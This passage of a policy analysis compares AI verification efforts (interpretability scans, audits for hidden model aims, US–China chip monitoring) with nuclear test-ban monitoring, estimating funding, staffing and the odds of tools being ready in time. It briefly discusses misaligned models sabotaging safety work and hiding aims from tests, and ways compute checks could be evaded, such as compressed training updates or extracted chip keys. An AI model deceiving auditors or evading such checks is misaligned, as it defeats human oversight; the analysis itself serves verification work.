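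Both governments ratified the treaty with new inspection rules, and it took effect on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after they had signed it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

Scientists had a longer head start on the final treaty, the comprehensive ban that opened for signature in September 1996. An international group of experts had been working on a monitoring network since 1976, and governments had run three large trials of it. The treaty calls for 337 stations and laboratories. The first stations passed certification in 2000, and about nine in ten now have. The unfinished network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

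| Step | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and launch the first Vela satellites | September 1959 | October 1963 | 4 years |
| Negotiate and carry out the joint experiment | November 1987 | September 1988 | 10 months |
| Bring the 150-kiloton treaty into force | July 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years |
| Build the global monitoring network | September 1996 | About 90% complete in 2026 | 30 years so far |
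| Bring the comprehensive ban into force | September 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |

Politics caused most of the long delays. Ten months of negotiation and fieldwork helped settle a dispute that had held up the 150-kiloton treaty for over a decade, and the delay to the comprehensive ban has little to do with seismology. But technical doubt gave opponents of each treaty a respectable argument, and Vela's early results reduced the number of inspections in dispute. The joint experiment could happen quickly because the equipment already existed when the two governments became willing to use it.

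Funding for monitoring research was falling when it was needed for the test-ban treaties. According to the National Research Council, the seismic research budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $10 million in 1974, the year of the 150-kiloton treaty, although part of the earlier money may have gone on building seismic arrays. In the first financial year after the comprehensive ban opened for signature, the government planned to spend $8.8 million on outside research into monitoring, down from about $12 million. Funding for one university programme had been so unstable that many leading seismologists stayed away.

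### How far the comparison holds

Amodo, which builds AI verification hardware and so has an interest in the comparison, cites Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models. It dates the field of AI verification from April 2020. In early 1966, when Vela was as old as AI verification is now, it had satellites in orbit and seismographs in dozens of countries, while AI verification has pilots and prototypes.

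AI verification has some advantages that could help it catch up. The most powerful AI chips are concentrated in large data centres, whereas nuclear monitors had to watch oceans, deserts and outer space. Engineers can revise software in days, while satellite designers had to wait for the next launch. Harack also notes that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, and that modern cryptography already supports verification on a global scale over the internet. Even so, Harack thinks governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. That is closer to the pace of the Vela satellites than to that of the 150-kiloton treaty.

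AI training is harder to verify than nuclear testing in several other ways. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the 1963 treaty could rely on each side's own instruments, but a training run sends out no such signal. Harack concludes that spying from outside can reveal how many data centres a rival has built, but not reliably what they are computing. Governments would therefore need access to each other's sites from the beginning. For nuclear tests, the superpowers took 30 years from the first talks to get that access.

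The thing being checked also changes much faster in AI than in nuclear testing. Explosions obeyed the same physics in 1995 as in 1965, so old seismometers remained useful, and decades of records made them more useful. A test for hidden aims may need new work for every generation of models, and new generations arrive every few months. Chip monitoring is somewhat less affected because chips stay in use for years, but new training methods can still undermine a rule about how chips may communicate.

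Alignment researchers face a problem close to the one behind the dispute over Soviet yields. Seismologists calibrated their formula on explosions in Nevada, where they knew the true yields, and it gave wrong estimates for explosions in Kazakhstan. Alignment researchers calibrate their tests for hidden aims on models in which they planted the aims, because they know what those aims are. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually corrected the formula's errors by measuring explosions at each other's sites. Nobody can yet make the equivalent measurement of a model that developed a hidden aim by itself.

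## People, money and hardware

The American budget for seismic research fell by about two thirds in the four years before the 150-kiloton treaty, which depended on that research. By contrast, funding for AI safety research is growing. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

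Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of this work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven such funders, and its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. The 2026 total also relies on rough guesses and includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation had pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year across all its causes.

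AI companies spend far more. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies spending of about $230 million a day, including the cost of serving customers. At that rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of the year's philanthropic funding for AI safety in about eight days.

The workforce has grown more slowly than the funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety work grew from 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and non-technical work from 100 to 500. The technical figures imply growth of about 26% a year, whereas Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026.

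### Interpretability

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have two of the leading interpretability teams, but haven't published what they spend on them. IFP notes that American law requires companies to publish almost nothing about how many researchers they employ or how they divide their computing power. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in safety research, but doesn't give an amount that could be compared with another company's budget. It did disclose its $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers.

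Grants to academic groups are much smaller than the largest grants to non-profits. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. Over three years, the smallest grant would provide $100,000 a year, which may not pay for one experienced researcher. Applications closed in May 2026, so a three-year project would finish in 2029 at the earliest, about two years after a company might want the results for a hand-off. A broader programme, Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offered some projects $5 million or more.

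The biggest new commitment is to Resolution, a non-profit whose aims are close to the assurance standard. Its researchers will look for principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in tests to behave well outside them too. They will combine mathematical theory with experiments, so their work is broader than interpretability. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. That is quick for a new institution, but too late for the first hand-off if the fast forecasts are right.

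### Evaluations

Government budgets for evaluation are easier to find. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and the science ministry, DSIT, plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation. The money also has to pay for alignment research and other work besides testing models.

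The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, puts CAISI's latest allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year.

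IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, which would bring it to roughly the British level. IFP thinks managing a response to automated AI research would probably take far more. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has recommended $50–100 million. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

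Independent evaluators are expanding too. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. The recommended funding averages about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. The staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the OpenAI break-out. FAR.AI, another independent research group, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Most of these groups also do research other than evaluation, so their budgets can't be added up to give a total for testing.

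### Compute verification

Far fewer people work on compute verification. IFP counts "barely 50" worldwide, and calls even that optimistic. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people and says the field is short of talent, funding and coordination. A May 2026 workshop drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but it covered the verification of AI systems more broadly, and attendees may not work on the subject full time.

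The published sums are also small. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million in total for designs, prototypes and attempts to break them. Lucid Computing, which runs the testbed for attacks on verification equipment, has fifteen people and raised $13 million from investors in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Its commercial product is proof of where a customer's AI model ran, so not all of that money will go into tools for treaties.

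The hardware is expensive for a small research team but cheap for a government or an AI company. Most of the figures below come from IFP, whose two figures for secure data centres come from the research institute RAND. The last two figures below are Plan A's estimates, taken from Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

| What the money would buy | Estimated cost |
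|---|---|
| One advanced AI server | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| One rack-scale system | More than $3 million |
| An ideal cluster for building and testing prototypes | Tens of millions |
| A small data centre secure enough to protect model weights from states | $37–50 million |
| A full-size version of that data centre | $277–345 million |
| The initial verification hardware for a US–China deal | Single-digit billions |
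| Verification equipment for each new data centre | 0.1–1% of the data centre's cost |

The last row works out to $10–100 million for a data centre costing $10 billion. RAND's secure data centres would need changes before they could serve as verification sites, because equipment that lets outsiders check a building can also give attackers another way in. IFP therefore recommends building a separate pilot for verification.

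### What another year's money can buy

Research teams can now get funding quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks.

Hardware is one of the easier things for a funder to buy. IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck in prototyping verification technology, and a funder could remove much of that bottleneck by buying equipment or persuading AI companies to lend some. Doubling the workforce would not be expensive either. IFP's proposal for CAISI works out at about $457,000 per member of staff, so 50 more people would cost about $23 million a year. Adding a $50 million prototyping cluster would bring the first-year total to about $73 million, which is about 7% of what Coefficient Giving expects to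 commit in 2026.

Prizes can also produce results quickly when the goal is easy to specify. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions awarded more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. IFP reports average speed-ups ranging from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and 150 times in one category. If an 11.3-fold gain applied to the system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a language model, the proof would take about 71 seconds. IFP suggests similar prizes for methods that use power consumption to tell training from inference when the operator is trying to disguise which one is running. The AI Futures Project is considering prizes for further research on Plan A. A prize for detecting a hidden aim that arose by accident would be harder to award, because the judges wouldn't know the right answer.

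Evaluators could spend more on hard tasks. Preparing 50 month-long tasks would take 150 person-months of expert time, which would cost about $5.7 million at the CAISI rate.

More money barely shortens some steps. In the earlier example, building took 12 of the tool's 28 months. If extra teams halved the building time alone, the job would still take 22 months, and even an instant prototype would leave 16. Parallel teams can try several designs at once, which makes it more likely that one works, but engineers can't fix a weakness before someone has found it.

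### Shortages that money doesn't quickly end

Experienced researchers are the scarcest resource for interpretability and alignment. Resolution is a new organisation whose founders come mainly from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a smaller research group, so in its first year it will partly move existing researchers around. The founders admit they may worsen the shortage by competing with other new groups for the same people. They also don't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, although the next experienced researchers would have to come from that group.

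Kairos, an organisation that helps people enter the field, has raised $50 million to fund two years of work. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. This should increase the number of newcomers well before it increases the number of people able to lead a difficult audit. Funders have the same shortage. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress".

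Funding can help outsiders get access to the strongest models, but it is not always enough. Resolution predicts that some leading models will stay private for long periods and that companies may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack good security. A large grant can pay for security, and one large organisation can spread the cost over many projects. But if a government also helps decide who gets access, the company may be unable to share the model at all.

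Trust between governments is even harder to secure with funding. Participants in Cankaya's workshop found that China had a small but growing AI safety community and essentially no one working on treaty verification. American funding could even make a tool less acceptable to the Chinese government. IFP acknowledges that US government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the technology. Ideally, it says, several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to observe it. It still favours starting without the other governments because it thinks speed matters more. That would produce a prototype sooner, but Chinese engineers might then want to take it apart and redesign it before their government relied on it.

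### Whether extra money still helps

Several grantmakers argue that the field can't absorb much more money at once. EA Funds, which makes small grants, says the shortage is of organisations, because only an organisation can hire people and run projects. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy, with much of the early spending going toward AI. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) calls the difficulty of using such sums well the "absorption problem".

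The money may not arrive on that scale. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that the estimate assumes donors will give away around 10% of the capital each year, while wealthy donors have given 1–1.5% in the past. At those rates the total would be roughly $4–15 billion across all causes. Delay could matter as much as the amount. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which traces 18 research directions since 2005, finds that money and researchers' attention usually arrive years apart.

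Coefficient Giving, however, says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, and has approved most of its largest grants this year. It also expects to turn down many good proposals. Nobody has measured how much progress the latest $100 million bought compared with the previous $100 million, so the evidence for diminishing returns is mostly reports about hiring.

The argument for small sums is that they can make a difference in areas where few people have worked. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. From 2017, its previous fund for such work made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Cankaya thinks a single person with the right skills can still make a difference in compute verification. Both have an interest in saying so, since EA Funds is raising money and Cankaya was recruiting. EA Funds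 also expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is a stronger example. It took roughly half a person-year, which would cost about $240,000 at the CAISI rate, yet it changed several leading forecasts. METR could do the study this cheaply because Anthropic gave it access to internal data, which even a much larger budget could not have bought.

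The two views mostly concern different kinds of work. Interpretability teams compete for a few hundred people with relevant experience, so a large new grant may mainly raise salaries or move researchers between employers. Compute verification is also short of people, but many of the engineers it needs already work elsewhere, designing network equipment, securing hardware or building fast trading systems. A funder could hire some of them within a year. They would have to learn what a treaty requires, but they could start from established engineering methods.

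## Calculating the gap and finding the bottleneck

Whether spending money can get a tool finished in time depends on how much faster the work has to go. This required speed-up equals the expected time to finish at the present pace divided by the time left before the need date. Each input to the calculations below is either sourced, meaning published, or illustrative, meaning a round number that shows how the method works.

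### The required speed-up

For interpretability, Amodei's April 2025 forecasts supply both numbers (sourced): 5–10 years to a reliable "MRI for AI", and extremely capable AI as soon as 2026 or 2027. Taking the later year leaves about two years:

required speed-up = (5 to 10 years of work) / (2 years available) = 2.5 to 5

Interpretability would therefore have had to advance 2.5 to 5 times as fast as it was in early 2025. The required speed-up grows if work continues at the old pace. By December 2026, 20 months of the work would be done, leaving 3.3 to 8.3 years of work at that pace. If the need date is the end of 2027, about 13 months away, progress now has to be 3.1 to 7.7 times as fast as in early 2025.

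More time would lower the required speed-up. Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. Using all of a two-year lead that way would have doubled the time available and cut the required speed-up to between 1.25 and 2.5.

The division assumes that the total amount of research needed is known and that progress is steady, and neither is true of interpretability. Nobody knows how to convert the number of features found, or the success rate of AI auditors, into a fraction of the work done. Progress also comes in jumps. Amodei noted that a year before his essay, nobody could trace a language model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it.

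Some of the work also can't be sped up. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of it has to proceed at the old pace, perhaps because researchers must wait for new models to test their methods on. To make the whole job 2.5 times as fast, they would have to do the rest seven times as fast, since 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/7) = 2.5. A fivefold speed-up would be impossible, because the slow part alone would take 30% of the original time and only 20% would be available.

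The required speed-up is still useful as a warning. If it is near 1, good management and some extra staff might be enough, but at 5 the plan depends on a breakthrough, a later deadline or a different tool.

### The chance that a tool is ready first

Both dates in the calculation are uncertain, and a single ratio doesn't show this. Suppose AI able to take over a company's research arrives around 2031, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a tool for checking it is ready around 2033, with a standard deviation of 4 years. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the average.) All four numbers are illustrative. The arrival date is a year earlier than the one from METR's simple model and several years later than the earliest forecasts.

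The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average dates. The tool is expected 2 years after the AI.
2. Find the uncertainty in that gap. If the two dates are independent, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 years.
3. Divide the gap by its uncertainty, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. The tool is first only if the gap turns out at least 0.4 standard deviations smaller than expected.
4. Look up the share of a bell curve that lies more than 0.4 standard deviations below the average. It is about 34%.

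A tool expected to be two years late therefore has about a one-in-three chance of being on time. The table shows how much that probability changes when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Chance that the tool is ready first |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| AI arrives around 2028 | 16% |
| AI arrives around 2035 | 66% |
| The tool must be ready a year before the AI | 27% |
| The tool takes 28% longer than planned | 23% |
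| The tool takes 51% longer than planned | 16% |
| The two dates tend to move together (correlation 0.5) | 29% |
| The two dates tend to move apart (correlation −0.5) | 37% |
| The tool's date is twice as uncertain | 41% |
| AI arrives around 2028 and the tool takes 51% longer | 5% |

The two overruns are the average for IT projects worldwide and the median for British IT projects in the UK government's data. The tool was about six years away, so a 28% overrun adds 1.7 years and a 51% overrun adds 3.1. This outside-view correction is appropriate if the 2033 estimate came from adding up the stages of a plan. If the estimate already drew on how similar projects turned out, the correction would count the same delays twice.

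Dependence between the dates is harder to judge. With a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty in the gap becomes √(3² + 4² − 2ρ × 3 × 4). A positive correlation seems plausible because AI that speeds up capabilities research would also speed up work on tools. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that the tool is ready first from 34% to 29%. The tool is expected after the AI, so it can be ready first only if the gap differs enough from its expected value, and a positive correlation makes large differences less likely. If AI were expected around 2035, after the tool, the same correlation would raise the chance from 66% to 71%.

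There are also reasons to expect a negative correlation. Fast AI progress can make a tool obsolete before anyone finishes it, and a company racing its competitors may take chips and staff away from safety work. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog also warns that if the best models are misaligned, developers will either lose a great deal because they can't trust the models' help, or trust it and let the models sabotage the work. Researchers may therefore need the tool before they can safely use AI to finish it early.

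In the row for a more uncertain tool, doubling the uncertainty raises the chance that the tool is ready on time to 41%, without any more research. When a tool is expected to be late, more uncertainty about its date pushes this chance toward 50%. A team could therefore make its project look more likely to finish on time by reporting more uncertainty about the date.

A bell curve is also the wrong shape, because it gives both the AI and the tool some chance of arriving before December 2026, even though neither has arrived yet. Discarding those dates lowers the result in the main example only from 34% to 33% and raises the 2028 result from 16% to about 18%. Real forecasts can be much more lopsided. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A bell curve through both points would put over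 40% of its probability before the date Halstead made the forecast. With forecasts like this, it is better to have a computer draw one date from each distribution many thousands of times and count how often the tool comes first.

### When a plan needs several tools

Most plans depend on more than one tool. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs three tools, whose chances of being ready in time are 35%, 50% and 60%. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three are ready is 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.60, or about 10%. If they aren't independent, the probability could be as low as zero, which would happen if the circumstances that favour one tool always hold back another. It can't exceed 35% in any case, because all three tools can't be ready more often than the least likely one is.

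If a plan needs only one of the three tools, rather than all of them, the chance that it has what it needs rises from 10% to 87%, assuming the tools are independent. This is because the probability that none is ready is 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.13. Even if they are not independent, the chance that at least one is ready cannot be lower than 60%, the chance for the tool most likely to be ready.

Real plans mix the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four necessary tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that the models have the required properties, that the known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has hidden data centres. The paper also describes six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle do all four tasks: security features inside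 chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Designers can gain a lot by making the parts of these different layers work together. If, for illustration, two layers each have an independent 50% chance of being able to do each of the four tasks, one layer can do all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the chance that at least one of the two can is about 12%. But if inspectors can use one layer for some tasks and the other layer for the rest, each task has a 75% chance of being covered, and all four are covered with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

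Substitutes are worth this much only if the same event doesn't disable them all. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to be available soonest, because whistleblowers need no new technology, while states could still evade the chips, taps and sensors until research advances. They also warn that automation reduces the number of people who could expose a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person in a secret project that size had an illustrative 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. With 20 people and a great deal of AI, it would be 18%. So the substitute available soonest would weaken just as AI research became automated, which is when a treaty would depend on it most.

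### A schedule for three arrival dates

The table applies the comparison to the main tools. It assumes that work proceeds at full effort from January 2027 and that AI able to take over a company's research arrives in January of the year shown. Each tool is needed by that January, except the measure of research speed, which was already due in November 2026. The levels are rough positions on the nine-step readiness scale.

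| Tool | Present level | Lead time | Shortfall, 2028 | Shortfall, 2031 | Shortfall, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI's effect on research speed, at every leading company | 7, at one company | 6–12 months (illustrative) | About 1 year | About 1 year | About 1 year |
| Company's own check of which model produced a reply | 7 | Up to 1 year (illustrative) | None | None | None |
| Capability tests on tasks that take people weeks | 3 | 6–12 months per set (illustrative) | None | None, if renewed | None, if renewed |
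| Audits that work on models hiding their aims | 3–4 | 2–5 years (illustrative) | 1–4 years | 0–1 year | None |
| Reliable interpretability scan | 4 | 3.3–8.3 years (sourced, Amodei) | 2.3–7.3 years | 0–4.3 years | 0–0.3 years |
| Assurance that a model has no dangerous hidden aim | 2 | Longer than for the scan, but nobody has a good estimate | More than 2.3 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| Complete chip monitoring between the US and China | 4 | 2–4 years (partly sourced) | 1–3 years | None | None |
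| Verification features built into new chips | 2, between rivals | 2–5 years (sourced, Scher and Thiergart) | 1–4 years | 0–1 year | None |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the lead time for new chips, which includes the time for them to replace most of the old ones. Fitting secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures to existing hardware would take one to three years. These estimates assume strong political support, as does Plan A's estimate for chip monitoring. January 2027 is an optimistic start date, because barely 50 people work on compute verification.

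An overrun would also change the middle column. If complete chip monitoring took 28% longer than planned, the range would become 2.6–5.1 years, and the system could be over a year late for arrival in 2031.

Companies can make the same comparison with their own published dates. Anthropic expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time AI transforms its research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. But its target for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027, several months later. It also doubts that isolated networks are feasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". So any plan that relied on a fully isolated network to stop a state from stealing model weights would already fall short at the most advanced company it covers.

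### Tracing the critical path

A shortfall shows that a tool is late, but not which step is holding it up. For that, a planner traces the critical path, the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the earliest possible finish. Take chip monitoring between the United States and China, and use the middle of each range from the two-to-four-year estimate: 18 months to build the system, 9 to test it under attack and 9 to install it. Suppose the governments negotiate for 24 months while the engineers work (illustrative), and that installation can't begin until both have finished:

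time to finish = longer of (18 + 9) and 24, plus 9 = 36 months

The engineering takes 27 months and the negotiation takes 24, so the engineering is on the critical path and faster diplomacy alone would save no time. If extra money halved the building time, the engineering would take only 18 months, but the whole project would still take 33 because the negotiation would become the bottleneck. Halving the negotiation time as well would bring the total down to 27 months. If the negotiation took 16 years, as long as the 150-kiloton nuclear treaty took to go from signature to entry into force, faster engineering would make little difference.

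In this example, the system is finished in January 2030, which is two years late if arrival is in 2028, one year early if it is in 2031, and five years early if it is in 2035. The likely bottleneck therefore depends on the arrival date, and even more on the end state.

| End state | Bottleneck if AI arrives in 2028 | In 2031 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching misaligned models | Audits that a model can't recognise as tests | The same | Renewing the audits for each generation of models |
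| Pausing, then handing over to AIs | Evidence that the models aren't scheming | The same | The same, though a reliable scan may help |
| US–China deal | Building and testing the chip monitors | Agreement between the two governments | Agreement between the two governments |
| Halt | Agreement to admit inspectors | Agreement, then finding banned research | Agreement, then finding banned research |
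| Conditional pacing | Measuring research speed at every leading company | Proving that chips moved to permitted uses | Proving that chips moved to permitted uses |

The hand-off has the bottleneck that is hardest to remove. Its critical path includes finding a method that detects aims nobody planted and then proving that the method works, and no one knows how long that will take. Faster chips or larger grants may shorten the work, but no one can say by how much. The company can't leave it until after the hand-off, because by then it will have already trusted the models.

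A halt could begin much sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology, since inspectors could count chips and set up cameras in data centres right away if governments let them in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes building the ability to stop AI development before there is agreement to use it, because learning how to resume safely might take decades of research. Under this plan, the halt can work even if tools for understanding models arrive very late, but people would have to keep it in force until then.

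The US–China deal is unusual because its first tool would give researchers more time to develop the others. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Amodei's forecast leaves 3.3–8.3 years of interpretability work, which researchers could finish in ten years at 0.3 to 0.8 times their current pace. Until the deal exists, though, they can't plan on having that decade. The chip monitors and the agreement are therefore bottlenecks for interpretability as well, even though they reveal nothing about a model's goals.

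### False precision

A result such as 34% is only as reliable as the dates used to calculate it. If the arrival date moved a year and a half earlier, the 34% would fall to 24%. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved earlier by that much in the first-quarter update he wrote with colleagues. Agreement between forecasts can make the dates seem more reliable than they are. In August, three extrapolation methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favored what they already believed.

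They also try to allow for steps that their model leaves out. Until recently, it omitted the time a company needs to retrain its AI models with newly discovered algorithms. Halstead now gives a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck will make the period between an Automated Coder and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI last at least six months. A tool's schedule needs a similar allowance because plans usually leave out unforeseen steps. Amodo, for example, discovered that wiping large disks could take a day.

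The best check is to repeat the calculation across the plausible range of every input and keep only the conclusions that hold throughout. The chances in the table run from 5% to 66%, so we can't tell from it whether the tool will be on time. But if AI arrives around 2028, the chance of having it on time stays below 30%, whichever one of the other changes also applies. A planner can rely on that conclusion without believing any of the exact percentages.

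### Milestones without the ability

A team can meet a milestone without gaining the ability that the milestone was supposed to represent. Anthropic's trial secure environment, for example, broadly met its goal but lacked the matching physical security. Marking the environment as done would be a mistake in a schedule that depended on keeping out a hostile state.

Sometimes the ability disappears after a team has met the milestone. Scher and Thiergart worked out a bandwidth limit for groups of 128 H100 chips. Training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the usual way would require each group to send 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times the 85 or so kilobytes per second needed to answer text requests. But known techniques let groups of chips exchange updates about a hundred times less often and compress them about a hundredfold. If both savings apply together, training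 needs only about 13 megabytes per second, roughly 150 times as much as answering text requests.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow such training about a hundredfold. Another hundredfold reduction in communication would cancel that slowdown. The equipment would still be in place, inspectors could confirm that it was working, and the milestone would still count as met.

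The check is an acceptance test in which people who didn't build the tool try to defeat it. They should agree beforehand on what counts as failure, and repeat the test whenever models or training methods change substantially. The plan can still list milestones such as "monitors installed in ten data centres" as signs of activity, but only the test's results should change a tool's readiness date.

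### Requirements that nobody has defined

Some tools have dates but no clear requirement. Amodei's 2027 goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" doesn't define which problems count, what share is "most" or how often a reliable tool may fail. From the same evidence, one reader could conclude that the goal had been met and another that it was years away.

Levels of confidence can be just as vague. When Anthropic set its alignment goal for October 2026, it had "high confidence" in the parts that didn't involve interpretability and "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. Suppose, for illustration, that "high" means a 90% chance of success and that the two sets of parts succeed or fail independently. The chance of meeting the whole goal is then 45% if "moderate" means 50%, and 72% if it means 80%.

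Developers of compute verification have the same difficulty. Amodo Design says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim. An engineer could spend two years building a tool to prove that chips are running only finished models, then learn that governments wanted proof of which models the chips were running. IFP proposes a consortium that would define what its members want to verify, set a deadline for each technology, and track progress toward it.

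Even a precise requirement may be the wrong one. Baker and colleagues point out that a model might be dangerous even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that a country had trained it with fewer operations than the limit. Someone has to show separately that the rule achieves its purpose.

Before setting any dates, the planner can check each requirement by writing it as one sentence. One such sentence might be: "By the time a company hands its research to a model, independent auditors can detect at least 99% of models with a dangerous hidden aim, including models trained to evade them, and can show this on at least 300 models that they did not build." Two outsiders should be able to read the sentence, look at the same results and agree on whether the tool has passed. If they can't, the planner doesn't have a real readiness date for the tool, even if the schedule lists one.

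## What to do when a tool will be late

If AI that can take over a company's research arrives in 2028, most of the tools needed for a hand-off or a US–China deal will be late, some by several years. A planner who expects this can use a cruder existing check, delay the AI, speed up work on the missing tool, or change the plan to rely less on it.

### Using a cruder check

Crude checks are easiest to find for computing power, because access to data centres can make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart argue. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras, look for tampering and review the site's security, according to MIRI's *Summary* of their work. With temporary access to samples of a site's work, inspectors could also learn its normal power use and network traffic, then watch from outside for changes.

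The main problem with a late tool is that inspectors who can't tell permitted work from forbidden work may have to stop both. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable deal today would need either large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. It warns that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing" without better tools. If a $10 billion data centre has a useful life of five years, switching it off for one year wastes about $2 billion. Equipment to monitor the same data centre would cost $10–100 million at Plan A's estimated prices, which is 20 to 200 times less than the shutdown.

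Crude checks are also easier to evade. Watching only the largest data centres would encourage a cheater to spread its training over many small ones. MIRI thinks chips that can only run finished models would be a better safeguard, but someone would have to design them first. MIRI recommends tracking computing power by following chips more than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Several servers could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But a well-funded attacker could extract the chip's secret key and have a different device reply.

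If a deal came before the technology was ready, IFP thinks intelligence agencies would probably have to play a large part in certifying that the other side was complying. The agencies' evidence is hard to share because it can reveal how they got it, so an accusation might not persuade anyone else. Another warning sign would be chip factories shipping new chips faster than inspectors could locate them, because the share of chips unaccounted for would then grow even if every inspection went well.

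### Buying time

Even full access to a building does not reveal a model's aims, so a company without a test for hidden aims needs more time. If it leads its competitors, it can slow down and give up some of that lead. Governments can also agree to slow AI development, or use export controls to hold a rival back.

Amodei proposed using part of a lead over China to work on interpretability, and used the term "security buffer" for the extra time that export controls could provide. Without controls, Amodei expected the two sides to reach powerful AI at the same time, and neither would then dare to slow down.

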